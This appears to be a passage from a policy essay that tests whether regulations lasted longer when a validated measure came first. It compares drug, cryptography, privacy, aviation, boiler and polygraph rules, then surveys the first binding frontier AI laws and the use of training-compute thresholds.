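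The binding rules are getting stricter. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that a presidential order from June requires agencies to move their most important systems to quantum-resistant key agreement by 2030 and quantum-resistant signatures by 2031, and everything else by 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027.

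Officials have also begun to ask for systems in which a cipher is easy to replace. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) covers how to replace one without interrupting a service. This approach applies Collingridge's advice to cryptography. Croy's objection that flexibility costs money applies here too, but cryptographers at least know what risk they are paying to reduce, because they have seen enough methods fail to expect another failure, even though they cannot predict which method it will be.

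Replacing a cipher protects future messages but not encrypted data that someone has already copied. The NSA says that adversaries are already storing such data to read once they have the means.

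## Did rules last longer when a validated measure came first?

The answer depends on which cases are compared. Two cases suggest that having a measure first did not make rules last longer. Before the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), cryptographers could already count the keys an attacker would have to try, but the standard has since been withdrawn. Congress had no measure of disclosure when it passed the Privacy Act of 1974, which is still in force. Two other cases suggest the opposite. US officials could already measure the strength of antitoxin when Congress began licensing serums in 1902, and that law went 42 years without a major revision. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had no measure of the danger of recombinant DNA and rewrote its Guidelines after two and a half years. A fairer test scores all the main rules by the same standards.

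### Twelve rules, one set of standards

In the table, a measure counts as validated only if laboratories agreed on it before the rule and it tracked the harm or benefit in question. "Partly" means the measure tracked only some of that harm or benefit. A major revision replaced the rule or changed what it required of most people it covered. Content is "kept" if the original main requirements still apply, even if later laws re-enacted them or added more.

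| Rule | Did its authors know the mechanism? | Validated measure first? | Type of rule | Years to first major revision | In force? | Original content | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologics Control Act, 1902 | Partly | Yes: antitoxin strength | Process | 42 | Yes | Kept | Probably |
| Pure Food and Drugs Act, 1906 | Partly | Partly: contents, not cures | Performance | 6 | No | Kept | Partly |
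| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | Partly | Partly: sudden poisoning | Performance, tests not named | 24 | Yes | Kept | Probably |
| Drug Amendments, 1962 | Partly | Yes: controlled trials | Performance | 30 | Yes | Kept | Yes |
| NIH Guidelines, 1976 | Not of the harm | No | Process | 2.5 | Yes | Lost | Unknown |
| DO-178 (aviation software), 1982 | Yes | No | Process | 3 | Yes | Partly kept | Unknown |
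| Hesse's Data Protection Act, 1970 | Yes, for named records | No | Process | 8 | No | Kept | Unknown |
| US Privacy Act, 1974 | Yes, for named records | No | Process | None in almost 52 | Yes | Kept | Unknown |
| HIPAA safe harbor, 2000 | Partly | Partly: uniqueness | Proxy (list of identifiers) | None in 26 | Yes | Kept | Partly |
| DES, 1977 | Yes, insiders did | Yes: keys to try | Fixed cipher, 56-bit key | 22 | No | Lost | Partly |
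| 40-bit export limit, 1992 | Yes | Yes: keys to try | Number | 8 | No | Lost | Mostly not |
| AES, 2001 | Yes | Yes: keys to try, public attacks | Fixed cipher, 128 bits or more | None in 25 | Yes | Kept | Probably |

Several of these scores are debatable. The 1902 act did not mention antitoxin strength, but Ehrlich's method of measuring it was already five years old, and officials soon used it. The act's 42 years end in 1944, when Congress passed the Public Health Service Act, which covers biological products among much else, according to FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*. The 1906 act gets six years because the Sherley Amendment extended it to fraudulent claims of a cure in 1912. Counting to its replacement in 1938 would give 32 years, based on the FDA's enactment dates.

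In 1951, 13 years after the 1938 drug act, Congress restricted some drugs to prescription. That changed who could buy a drug but not the evidence of safety required, so the 1938 act counts as lasting until 1962. The 1962 law counts as lasting until 1992, when the FDA began approving some drugs based on a proxy for patient benefit. The FDA's 1970 definition of a well-controlled study doesn't count as a change because it explained what the law already required. The 1988 computer-matching amendment to the Privacy Act doesn't count either, because it added duties for agencies that compare files rather than replacing the act. Hesse replaced its data protection act in 1978.

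DES counts as a "yes" because anyone could work out how many keys it had, and that number indicated how much computing the only practical attack required. This rating is generous because a faster attack would have made the number irrelevant, and outsiders could not rule one out.

The success scores are the least certain. The NIH Guidelines are scored "unknown" even though nothing went wrong, because the danger may have been close to zero from the start, in which case the Guidelines would have had almost nothing to reduce. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* reported that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones over ten years without anyone demonstrating a hazard. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* says laboratory work had "proven to be generally safe" by 1982.

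### What the columns show

Rules that followed a validated measure have not survived more often than those that didn't. Excluding the three rules rated "partly", three of the five with a validated measure are still in force, as are three of the four without one. Legal survival is also a poor test of a rule's quality. In 1945 Congress required the FDA to test and certify penicillin, and it later extended this to all antibiotics. According to the FDA, the requirement ended in 1983 because it was no longer needed.

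Three of the five rules that followed a validated measure kept their original requirements, compared with two of the four that did not follow one. This difference is so small that changing one rule's score could reverse it.

The median time to first revision is 25 years for rules that followed a validated measure and five and a half years for those that didn't, if rules not yet revised are counted as revised today. But a short time to first revision is not necessarily a bad sign. Regulators rewrote the NIH Guidelines quickly because biologists learned that they were too strict, which is the kind of easy correction that Collingridge wanted. DO-178 was first revised after three years because engineers could not tell what it required. Both rank at the bottom by time to first revision, so that ranking does not distinguish prompt learning from poor drafting.

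The four rules marked "unknown" for success are the four that had no validated measure. Without one, nobody could say later whether the rule had improved the property it regulated. Among the rules that had a measure, success ranges from "yes" for the 1962 law to "mostly not" for the export limit. The export limit shows that a good measure doesn't help if the policy can't work.

Rules did not last longer when their authors understood the mechanism, either. Three of the six rules whose authors understood it well are still in force, compared with five of the other six. Drug laws lasted even though the biology was only half understood. The best-understood rule in the table may be the 40-bit limit, which the government dropped after eight years.

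### How little five fields can prove

The years column gives the strongest support for the idea that measures help. Among the earliest binding rules in each field, those for drugs and cryptography, which had a measure first, went longest before a major revision, at 42 and 22 years. The rules for privacy, aviation software and recombinant DNA, which did not have a measure first, went 8, 3 and 2.5 years.

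If measures made no difference, though, any two of the five fields would be equally likely to have the longest-lasting rules. There are 5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10 possible pairs, so the chance of getting drugs and cryptography by luck would be one in ten. Researchers commonly want that chance to be no more than one in twenty. Five fields split two and three cannot meet that standard, even with a perfect match. Six fields split three and three could just meet it, because there are 20 ways to choose three out of six.

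The table also has four columns where a match could have appeared: years, legal survival, content and success. If the columns were unrelated and each had a one in ten chance of a match, at least one would match about a third of the time.

Rules within a field are not independent, so the twelve rules should not be counted as twelve separate pieces of evidence. Congress wrote the 1938 act to replace the 1906 one and the 1962 law to amend the 1938 one. NIST adopted AES because DES was failing. The fields also overlap, since the NIH regulated vaccines and serums until 1972 and issued the recombinant DNA Guidelines four years later.

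Small comparisons can also lead to faulty reasoning. In *Quality Meets Quantity*, Sekhon criticises "Mill's methods", a traditional way of finding a cause by looking for the factor that separates a few successes from a few failures. These methods assume that a cause always produces its effect, in which case the Privacy Act alone would prove that a rule doesn't need a measure to last. If a measure only makes a rule more likely to last, one exception proves nothing, and the useful comparison is how often rules last with and without a measure. Sekhon's approach is the right one here, but it needs more cases than five fields can provide.

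### Changing the two most doubtful scores

The most doubtful date in the table is 1944, for the first major revision of the Biologics Control Act. In 1905 the government's laboratory issued an official unit of antitoxin strength, which held makers to a standard that Congress had not written. Coleman (2017), in *Early Developments in the Regulation of Biologics*, notes that the Public Health Service adopted important regulatory strategies that the act did not expressly authorise. If the 1905 standard counts as a major revision, the first one came only three years after the act.

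The measure behind DES is the most doubtful. On a strict reading it was not validated, because outsiders could not rule out a shortcut for breaking the cipher.

| Scoring | Median years, rules with a measure | Median years, rules without | Do the fields still match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the main table | 25 | 5.5 | Yes |
| 1902 act first revised in 1905 | 22 | 5.5 | No |
| DES had no validated measure | 27.5 | 8 | Yes, but drugs are then the only field with a measure, a one in five chance |
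| Both changes | 16.5 | 8 | No |

The gap between the medians remains after either change alone but narrows a lot when both are made. The match between fields disappears if the 1902 act gets its earlier date. It also disappears if the US Privacy Act replaces Hesse's law as the privacy rule, because no other field's rule has gone longer without a major revision. The three "partly" rules make less difference. If they are counted in the group with a measure, the medians are 24.5 and 5.5 years, and if they are counted in the other group, the medians are 25 and 8.

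There is a pattern in how soon people reopened the rules, but it depends on a few judgements about dates, so I wouldn't put much weight on it.

### Other explanations for why rules last

Six other features might explain the same outcomes. For each one, the next table shows how many rules with and without it are in force, and how many kept their original content.

| Feature | In force, with it | In force, without it | Content kept, with it | Content kept, without it |
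|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated measure first | 3 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| Scheduled review from the start | 1 of 2 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 2 | 7 of 10 |
| Process rule | 4 of 5 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 7 |
| Regulator with its own laboratory | 5 of 8 | 3 of 4 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 4 |
| Steady reports of accidents or harm | 4 of 5 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 7 |
| Deaths that prompted the rule | 3 of 3 | 5 of 9 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 9 |
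| Narrow scope | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

**Scheduled review.** Only the two encryption standards had regular five-year reviews from the start, and one of those standards is no longer in force. Promised reviews also may not happen. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, collected 32 reported US initiatives to revisit existing rules. They excluded more than half, either because they could not confirm that the initiatives had been carried out or because the changes were minor. Six of the excluded initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Others changed rules without gathering new evidence, or gathered evidence without changing the rules.

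Only five programmes both learned and changed their rules, among them US drug safety and aviation safety. In all five, one body assessed the evidence and a separate one decided whether to change the rule. The encryption standard DES comes close to learning without changing, since the government renewed it in 1993 although critics had been publishing designs for key-search machines since 1977.

McCray and colleagues see some decent reasons for leaving rules alone. Rules are hard to enforce when they may soon be relaxed, and some agency officials told them that a small budget for writing new rules left little for reopening old ones. The researchers also speculate that companies often prefer a poor rule to a changing one. These pressures would keep a rule in place whether or not it was based on a validated measure.

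The NIH Guidelines had no procedure for changes until their first major revision. After that, according to Talbot, the NIH amended them about every three months until at least August 1982. This greatly helped keep the Guidelines in force but did nothing to preserve their content.

Process rules, which specify how to do something, are in force slightly more often than the others, possibly because they contain nothing that can go out of date as visibly as a 40-bit key. But HIPAA's fixed threshold of 20,000 people has outlasted many flexible rules, and AES has a fixed minimum key length and shows no sign of trouble. AES differs from DES mostly in its security margin, since its minimum key is 72 bits longer.

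How long a rule lasts may depend more on whether the measure is written into the rule than on whether it was validated first. The drug laws of 1902, 1938 and 1962 all left the choice of test to officials, who replaced old tests without going back to Congress, and all three laws remain in force in some form. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) fixed its key length, so a longer key required a new standard. That would favour putting the duty in law and the measure in guidance, though three laws from one country and one field are thin evidence.

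*Commemorating the 80th anniversary* (Junod, 2018) reports that Harvey Wiley, the government's chief chemist, hoped his chemists would enforce the 1906 act by testing products and explaining violations to the offenders, who would then stop. His chemists were very good for their time. Yet by 1933 the FDA was calling the act obsolete, and it is the only one of the four drug laws that Congress replaced outright. Laboratories help regulators enforce a rule and improve its tests, but Wiley's could not fill the gaps in what the law covered.

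Rules seem to do well in fields where people regularly learn about failures. McCray and colleagues describe how the US National Transportation Safety Board sends teams to investigate every civil aviation accident. Congress made the board independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, after a dispute over cargo doors that had failed in flight on some DC-10s. The board has issued well over 10,000 safety recommendations across all kinds of transport, and the authorities have carried out more than 80 percent of them.

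Reporting on drugs was much weaker. A busy doctor had to suspect that a medicine was to blame, doubt the decision to prescribe it, and then file a report. The drug laws still score well, which suggests that something other than reporting explains their scores. Four of the five rules in this row are drug laws, so any feature unique to American drug regulation would look like a cause of durability. The row on deaths has the same problem.

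**Disaster.** All three rules that followed deaths from the regulated product are still in force: the 1902 act after the tetanus deaths, the 1938 act after Elixir Sulfanilamide, and the 1962 law after thalidomide. This is the best score in the table, but three rules picked at random from the twelve would all be in force about a quarter of the time. The score also depends on how broadly disaster is defined. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) says scholars commonly hold that new regulatory laws follow crises, and its examples include a novel, a campaigner's report, a gas leak and slow epidemics. Under a definition that broad, the 1906 act and the Privacy Act also qualify, and the score falls to four out of five.

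A disaster might make a law last longer by uniting people who would otherwise have fought over it. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that strong, unified coalitions in Congress write more durable laws than diverse ones do, and that later political conditions also affect whether Congress amends a law. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) uses survival analysis to study major repeals since 1877, and finds that they cluster when the majority party is ideologically united and has just returned from a long spell in the minority.

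Both studies cover far more than twelve cases, and their explanations of why some laws last don't rely on science. But only five rules in the table are acts of Congress. Of those five, only the Privacy Act came from a divided government, with a Republican president and a Democratic Congress, and it has gone the longest without a major revision.

Four of the six rules that cover a narrow set of products or a single task are in force, as are four of the six broader rules. Coleman gives a reason to doubt that narrow scope makes rules last. The Public Health Service generally read the 1902 act narrowly because it could not refuse to license products that didn't work and wanted as few worthless drugs as possible to carry a government licence.

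### Measuring the wrong thing

The three "partly" rules each had an accurate measure, one of a medicine's contents, one of the dose that kills half a group of rats, and one of the share of people who are unique on a few characteristics, but none of these measured the full harm.

A validated test that measures the wrong thing creates a different problem from having no test. The biologists at Asilomar knew that they were guessing and said so, and people went looking for evidence. A company with a clean result from the standard test has a reason to stop looking. It can also defend itself with that result, because a finding that two laboratories can reproduce is hard to dispute even when it is irrelevant.

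Courts have sometimes noticed when a measure had not been validated. In 1914, in a case about bleached flour under the 1906 act, the Supreme Court ruled that finding nitrite residues was not enough to ban the flour. The government also had to show a link between the additive and harm to people, which in effect meant validating the measure.

A mismatched measure does not seem to shorten a rule's life. All three "partly" rules kept their original content and went 6, 24 and (so far) 26 years without a major revision. Some of this durability reflects good drafting, since the 1938 act's open wording allowed better tests. The HIPAA safe harbor is more worrying, because researchers have since shown that people can be identified from data outside its list, and the list has not changed. A rule may therefore last partly because it looks precise enough that nobody questions it.

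### When the rule came before the measure

A rule can also come first and lead people to develop the measure. The recombinant DNA Guidelines are the clearest example. The NIH issued them in 1976 and proposed a programme of experiments on the risks of recombinant DNA research almost three years later, in April 1979. Talbot writes that such experiments provided part of the scientific support for later changes to the Guidelines. Similarly, but on a larger scale, the 1962 drug law made controlled trials standard practice.

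If rules produce measures, fields with long-lived rules may have good measures today even if the measures came later. The main table therefore counts only measures that existed before the rules. This doesn't rule out the possibility that a technology's maturity explains both. Mature technologies tend to have better measures, and their science changes more slowly, so their rules might last longer even without those measures. Antitoxin was a fairly settled product by 1902, while molecular biology was still changing quickly in 1976.

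Rules don't always lead to a measure, and DO-178 hasn't led to one in 44 years of use. McCray and colleagues suggest this happens because, once officials present a decision as final, agencies spend their research money on future decisions and outside funders see little point in studying a closed question. The NIH's limits were costly, and scientists could get them lifted by producing evidence. But an aircraft company that proved one of DO-178's 71 objectives useless would still have to persuade a committee, and then every regulator that accepts the standard, before it could save any money.

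## Evidence from other regulated technologies

The five fields are well documented and each shows a different kind of evidence, but they are not a random sample. Two other technologies seem to count against the idea that measurement makes rules last. Congress had good experiments on steamboat boilers before it passed a law that did almost nothing. Police and employers used the lie detector for decades although nobody had shown that it could detect lies.

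### Steamboat boilers

In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis, killing about 60 people. The House of Representatives asked the Treasury Secretary to investigate, and he paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to run experiments. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) says the payment is considered the first federal grant for scientific research.

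From 1831 to 1836 a team under the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache tested boilers, blowing some up in a quarry. The team showed that water in an overheated boiler did not split into hydrogen and oxygen, which many people believed then exploded. It also found that pumping water into a boiler full of very hot steam lowered the pressure, contrary to a theory that the water turned to vapour at once and burst the boiler. The tests also showed that a boiler could explode without a sudden rise in pressure.

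Congress knew about this work. *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports*, a book on the 1838 law, describes a Senate committee that met to consider the Institute's report. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, killing about 150 people, and Congress passed the law that summer. The law required inspections twice a year but gave the inspectors no criteria. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, whose only pay was a $5 fee from the boat's owner for each inspection. Many inspections were careless or fraudulent, and even a careful look at a boiler could not show whether it would burst.

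*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note on AI regulation, offers two explanations for the vagueness of the steamboat act. The more convincing one is that most people who understood steamboats had a financial stake in them, so judges struggled to find qualified inspectors who were independent. The note also suggests that legislators may have lacked expertise, but this is hard to accept because Congress had the results of five years of experiments.

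Vague wording alone also does not explain the failure of the 1838 steamboat act. The 1938 drug law was just as vague but worked much better. It left the choice of tests to an agency with its own scientists, while the 1838 act left it to scattered inspectors who depended on the boat owners.

The U.S. Congress tried again in 1852. It required inspectors to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working level. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or crack in the test without exploding. Congress also denied papers to passenger boats that did not comply and required engineers and pilots to get licences.

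Langlois and colleagues estimated how far passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers each year, which allowed them to calculate a rate of explosions. Averaging their yearly figures gives:

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Federal action |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1830 | 54 | None |
| 1831–1838 | 20 | Franklin Institute experiments |
| 1839–1852 | 9 | 1838 law |
| 1853–1860 | 2 | 1852 law |

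Boilers were getting safer throughout, so a fall in explosions after a law does not show that the law caused it. After allowing for the trend, the age of the boats and crowding, Langlois and colleagues detected no effect of the 1838 law. Their estimate for the 1852 law implies about 65 percent fewer explosions than without it.

That figure probably overstates the law's effect. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because a boat's pumps stopped feeding water to the boilers whenever the engine stopped. A pump that kept working at the dock came into wide use just before 1852, and glass water gauges became practical around 1850. In 1849 the patent office printed 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from the Franklin Institute's findings, which had first appeared in only 500 copies. One law and eight years of data are not enough to separate the law's effect from these other causes.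 The gap between the actual rate and the projected one also shrank from more than fourfold in 1853 to less than twofold in 1860, so the law may mainly have sped up improvements that would have come anyway.

The 1852 programme also included a more scientific instrument, the Evans safety guard, which did worse than the water test that any local inspector could repeat. The guard used a metal alloy that melted at a set temperature to warn the engineer that the boiler was too hot. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) traces it to government-funded research and reports that the Treasury had put it on hundreds of boats by 1855. Chemists were still trying to make an accurate alloy after the law had passed. Engineers called the guards "humbug" and resented losing control of their own machinery. The guards had worked in the laboratory but apparently did not work well on the river,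 and by the early 1860s they were gone.

The 1852 act lasted 19 years, compared with 14 for its predecessor. In 1865 the *Sultana*, which had a badly patched boiler and more than 2,400 people aboard, exploded, killing over 1,700 of them. In 1871 Congress replaced the act with one that put inspection under central control. Governments could understand boilers and still choose different kinds of rules. Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, contrasts France, which set safety standards for boilers, with Britain, which left safety to the industrialists.

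### The lie detector

In 1921 John Larson, a police officer and physiology student in Berkeley, California, built a machine that recorded blood pressure continuously while an examiner asked questions. An early case was a diamond theft in a boarding house where 90 women lived. One woman's blood pressure dropped sharply during her interview, and she confessed after several more days of questioning. Newspapers called the machine a "lie detector", which annoyed Larson.

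Lie detector examiners could measure blood pressure, but nobody had shown that a change in it meant a lie. Judges noticed this early, in the case of James Frye, who had confessed to murder but later claimed that his confession was false. A lie detector test supported him, but the court would not admit it. The 1923 ruling allowed scientific evidence only if scientists in the field generally accepted its method. This standard required validation of any measure, without naming specific ones, and federal courts used it until the Supreme Court replaced it in 1993.

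Employers had no such rule. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay on precedents for AI, reports that Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found in 1983 "limited scientific evidence" for the validity of lie-detector tests. The office also estimated that Americans outside the federal government were taking more than a million of these tests a year for hiring purposes.

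Hiring is a particularly bad use for a test like this. Suppose it flags 80 percent of liars and 15 percent of honest people. In a boarding house with one thief among 90 women, it would probably flag the thief and about 13 others, which might still help a detective. If an employer tested 10,000 applicants, 10 of them thieves, the test would flag about 8 thieves and 1,500 honest people.

The polygraph is partly regulated in the United States, although the essay calls it unregulated. In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which bars most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants and staff. The act exempts governments and has exceptions for some security and drug companies. Congress passed it 67 years after Larson's machine and has not made a major revision in the 38 years since.

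### Counting seven fields

Adding these cases to the five fields shows how much the comparison depends on how each case is scored. The first federal steamboat law lasted 14 years before a major revision, compared with 22 years for cryptography and 8 for privacy. But New York and Louisiana had regulated steamboats "long before", according to a document of the U.S. Congress, so the federal law counts as the first only if state laws are excluded. Whether or not steamboats are counted as having had a measure before their first rules, the fields that did have one still have the longest-lasting rules. If steamboats are counted as having had one, the probability of this pattern arising by chance is one in twenty.

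The match between having a measure and lasting depends on how the 1988 polygraph act is classified. The polygraph was never a validated measure of lying, and on that basis the act is a long-lasting rule without a measure, and the match disappears. But Congress was regulating the machine itself, and the Office of Technology Assessment had already reviewed the research on its accuracy. If that review counts as a measure, the match is perfect again, and the probability of a perfect match by chance falls to one in 35.

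This result is weak because it depends so heavily on one judgement. The one in 35 figure would also be misleading, because it assumes that the seven fields are an unbiased sample. Steamboats and the polygraph were added because they looked like awkward cases after the other five had been scored.

### Studies of more rules

McCray and colleagues started with 32 initiatives and narrowed them to five programmes. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush had given agencies 90 days to re-examine their rules. The researchers could take only eleven of the initiatives from a summary of the results, although it covered nearly 40 agencies. Lawyers, officials and others suggested twelve more, and the other nine were government-wide.

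The most developed of the five programmes is the American limit on particles in the air. Since 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had to review the science behind its air standards every five years. The first particle standard covered all suspended particles because people were worried about visible smoke. Studies then linked the harm more closely to small particles, and the agency changed the measure to particles under 10 micrometres and later to those under 2.5. Congress paid for research timed to inform the reviews. The agency often missed its deadlines, and some reviews began only after lawsuits, but the legal duty to review stayed in place. American drug laws worked in much the same way.

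The survey shows that planned revision is possible but rare. It doesn't show that planned revision makes rules better, since the researchers did not compare these programmes with similar ones that never revised anything. Their list also depended on which initiatives people remembered. Planned reviews also need money. Scientists used to update the recommended daily amounts of nutrients about every five years, but the reviews became irregular after their core funding ended in 1995.

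McCray and colleagues suggest using planned revision only where the facts are very uncertain or the stakes very high. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends it as the default for emerging technologies, because regulators start with little information and the technology keeps changing. The argument is reasonable, but all five programmes were in established fields, so they provide little evidence for it.

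Political scientists have looked at many more laws. Maltzman and Shipan looked at whether government was divided and how far the House and Senate disagreed when a law passed, and found that unified coalitions write more durable laws. The two steamboat laws don't fit this pattern, though two exceptions are only weak evidence against a statistical tendency. Democrats held the presidency and both chambers in 1838, while a Whig president signed the 1852 law from a Democratic Congress, yet the 1852 law lasted longer. A bigger limitation is that studying amendments misses changes made without amending the statute, such as when the EPA changed what it measured in the air and the FDA defined a well-controlled trial.

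In *When risks cannot be seen*, Bonnin Roca, Vaishnav and colleagues studied one "extreme case", the 3D printing of metal parts. A printer melts metal powder in layers, and small variations can leave flaws inside a part that are hard to find afterwards. When such parts go into aircraft, regulators must keep them safe without removing the incentive to improve an immature process. Inspecting the finished part is not enough, as with aviation software, so how it is made also matters. An extreme case makes this problem easy to see, but it cannot show how common the problem is or whether rules written in response last.

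### How reviews for AI chose their cases

Several reviews have compared regulated technologies to find lessons for AI. Vermeer chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments handled them, but also because the cases differed from one another. This is a sensible way to test popular analogies, but famous cases may not be typical. Among other things, he compared how far people agreed on the risks and whether there were physical assets to control. People can agree on a risk without being able to measure it. The scientists at Asilomar, for example, ranked experiments by guesswork.

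*AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is the most systematic search for precedents. It scores US federal agencies on five features, including the share of staff with doctorates and the fines imposed on large companies. Three of the scores are based on counts of certain terms in federal regulations, such as those for risk assessment. The EPA ranked first, followed by the Federal Reserve.

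Word counts can be badly misleading about an agency. The FDA has demanded controlled trials for decades, yet it scored zero for assessing uncertainty, and its highest-scoring regulation was on food labelling. The researchers reasonably present their results as suggestions for case studies, not as a final ranking. But the scores describe current rules, after decades of revision, so they cannot show what an agency could measure when it wrote its first rule.

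*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* mostly examines laws that failed or did harm. It argues that regulation succeeds only with technical expertise, central oversight and a way to adapt, but a sample of mostly failures cannot establish what success requires. Its most interesting case on measurement is Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which limited steam vehicles on roads to four miles per hour, and two in towns, and required a person with a red flag to walk ahead. Speed is easy to measure, but the rule was still bad because Parliament had set the limit for steam engines weighing up to 14 tons, and it later applied equally to one-ton cars. Parliament did not raise the limit until 1896, 31 years after the Act.

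The Microsoft series that includes the study by Benamouzig and Carpenter comes closest to addressing measurement, since all eight of its case studies are about evaluation and testing. But fields picked for what they can teach about testing are likely those where testing became important, which would leave out technologies that regulators never learned to measure.

A fairer study would start from a complete list of federal regulations, like the one Anderson-Samways and colleagues searched, and randomly select first rules from it. One group of researchers would record what regulators could measure when they wrote each rule. A second group, without seeing the first group's findings, would record how long each rule lasted. Sixty rules would be enough to detect a large difference, though finding out what officials could measure when they wrote a single rule in 1910 might take weeks.

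## What the first binding rules on frontier AI measure

Governments were already writing laws for AI while scholars searched older technologies for lessons about it. China's rules on chatbots took effect in 2023, and the European Union and California followed. Companies had learned that spending more on training made their models more capable, but nobody could predict which abilities a new model would gain. Lawmakers therefore had to choose something other than those abilities to measure.

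### What the rules demand

The table covers the five sets of rules that matter most to companies building frontier models. Only China's contains a pass mark.

| Rule | Applies from | Who has extra duties | Main demand | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | Makers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents | A process, triggered by a number |
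| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Makers of models above 10^26 operations, if their revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents | Disclosure, triggered by numbers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California, with faster reporting | Disclosure |
| China's Interim Measures | August 2023 | Public chatbots that could influence opinion | Pass a security assessment before launch | Scores in a test of content |
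| US federal arrangements | June 2026 | Makers of the most capable models | Give the government early access | No published measure |

The EU's AI Act covers every company that offers a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists three duties for all of them: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological attacks, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control among these risks.

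The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin, the office can demand documents, get access to a model for testing, and order a company to fix problems. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies to evaluate models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" but doesn't specify which ones. The 1938 drug law was similarly unspecific when it required "adequate tests." Signing the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies an accepted way to show compliance, as DO-178 does for aircraft makers. Under the code, each company sets its own risk levels, tests its models against them and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable.

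Another part of the Act, on "high-risk" uses of AI such as screening job applicants, became law before the technical standards for it were ready. Companies were supposed to comply from August 2026 but did not have the standards they needed, as the law firm Cooley explains. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, August 2028. The delay did not affect the rules on general-purpose models.

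California's SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Large developers have to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. The law covers risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. These figures only determine which risks a company has to write about, because the law sets no acceptable probability for such an incident.

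*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's. The law is meant to produce the missing evidence. The companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check it. The checking looks like the weaker part, because the paper also says that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and New York gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

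China's Interim Measures require a security assessment for public chatbots that could influence opinion. Under a technical standard, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of harmless ones. The standard is formally a recommendation, but officials use it to judge applications.

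These are the only performance rules of the five, and they measure what a chatbot says. The standard's 31 listed risks range from subversion to breaches of privacy. A model could pass every test and still be very good at breaking into computers. Companies' scores are hard to compare because each company can write its own questions.

American federal rules have been the least stable. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered reporting on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A June 2026 order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions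 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls this a licensing system in practice. The Information, a news site, reported in November that the administration was refusing to share information on the framework, so outsiders can't tell what would make a model too dangerous to release.

### Why regulators count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model. If 10,000 chips each do 400 trillion useful operations per second for 30 days (2.6 million seconds), the total is 10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 2.6 million, or about 10^25 operations, which is the EU's threshold. A company can work this out before training starts, and an official can compare the answer with the company's purchases of chips and electricity.

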